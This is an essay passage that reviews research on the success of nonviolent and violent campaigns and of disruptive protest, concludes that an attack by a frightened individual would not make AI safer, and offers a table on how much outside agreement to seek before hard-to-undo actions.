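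Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government, drive out an occupier or win independence. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and the violent ones 26 per cent. Critics say that people may turn to violence mainly where peaceful methods have little chance, which would make violence look less effective than it is. Many of the campaigns classed as nonviolent also included some rioting. Chenoweth later found that both kinds had become less successful since 2010, when about 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns and 8 per cent of violent ones succeeded.

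These campaigns had far more participants than a lone attack and mostly aimed to remove rulers, not to change a law. Research on terrorism is closer in that respect. In 2006 Max Abrahms examined 28 terrorist groups and found that they achieved only 3 of their 42 political aims, though such a count depends on how a researcher defines success.

These studies don't support the idea that an attack by one frightened person would make AI safer. However, none of them was about AI, and they don't show that violence always fails.

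The evidence on nonviolent disruption is more evenly balanced. Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in 2020 that extreme tactics such as blocking a road reduced support for the protesters, although such tactics also attract attention. In 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted a motorway around London. Markus Ostarek and colleagues found that people who became more aware of the group afterwards also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate organisation.

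### How much agreement to seek

The harder an action is to undo, and the more it affects people who have not consented, the more agreement it needs from people outside one's own circle. The table applies this rule to some lawful actions and to others that may break a contract or the law.

| Action | Can others undo or outvote it? | Whose agreement to seek first |
|---|---|---|
| Voting or writing to a lawmaker | Yes | Nobody's |
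| Starting a local campaign group | Mostly | Someone who has run one |
| Speaking for a whole movement | Only in part | The groups whose reputation is at stake |
| Revealing a company's secrets | No | A lawyer, and an expert with no grievance against the company |
| Publishing a discovery that others could misuse | No | Several experts, including one who would rather keep it secret |

Violence is not in the table because agreement among its supporters could never stand in for the consent of the people it would hurt.

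For the other actions, the best person to ask is someone who might say no. A nurse in a campaign group will learn more from one well-informed person who usually disagrees with the group than from three friends in it. If she can't find anyone outside the group who thinks an irreversible step is wise, she should not take it. Asking may take only an afternoon, which even someone with a very short deadline can spare.
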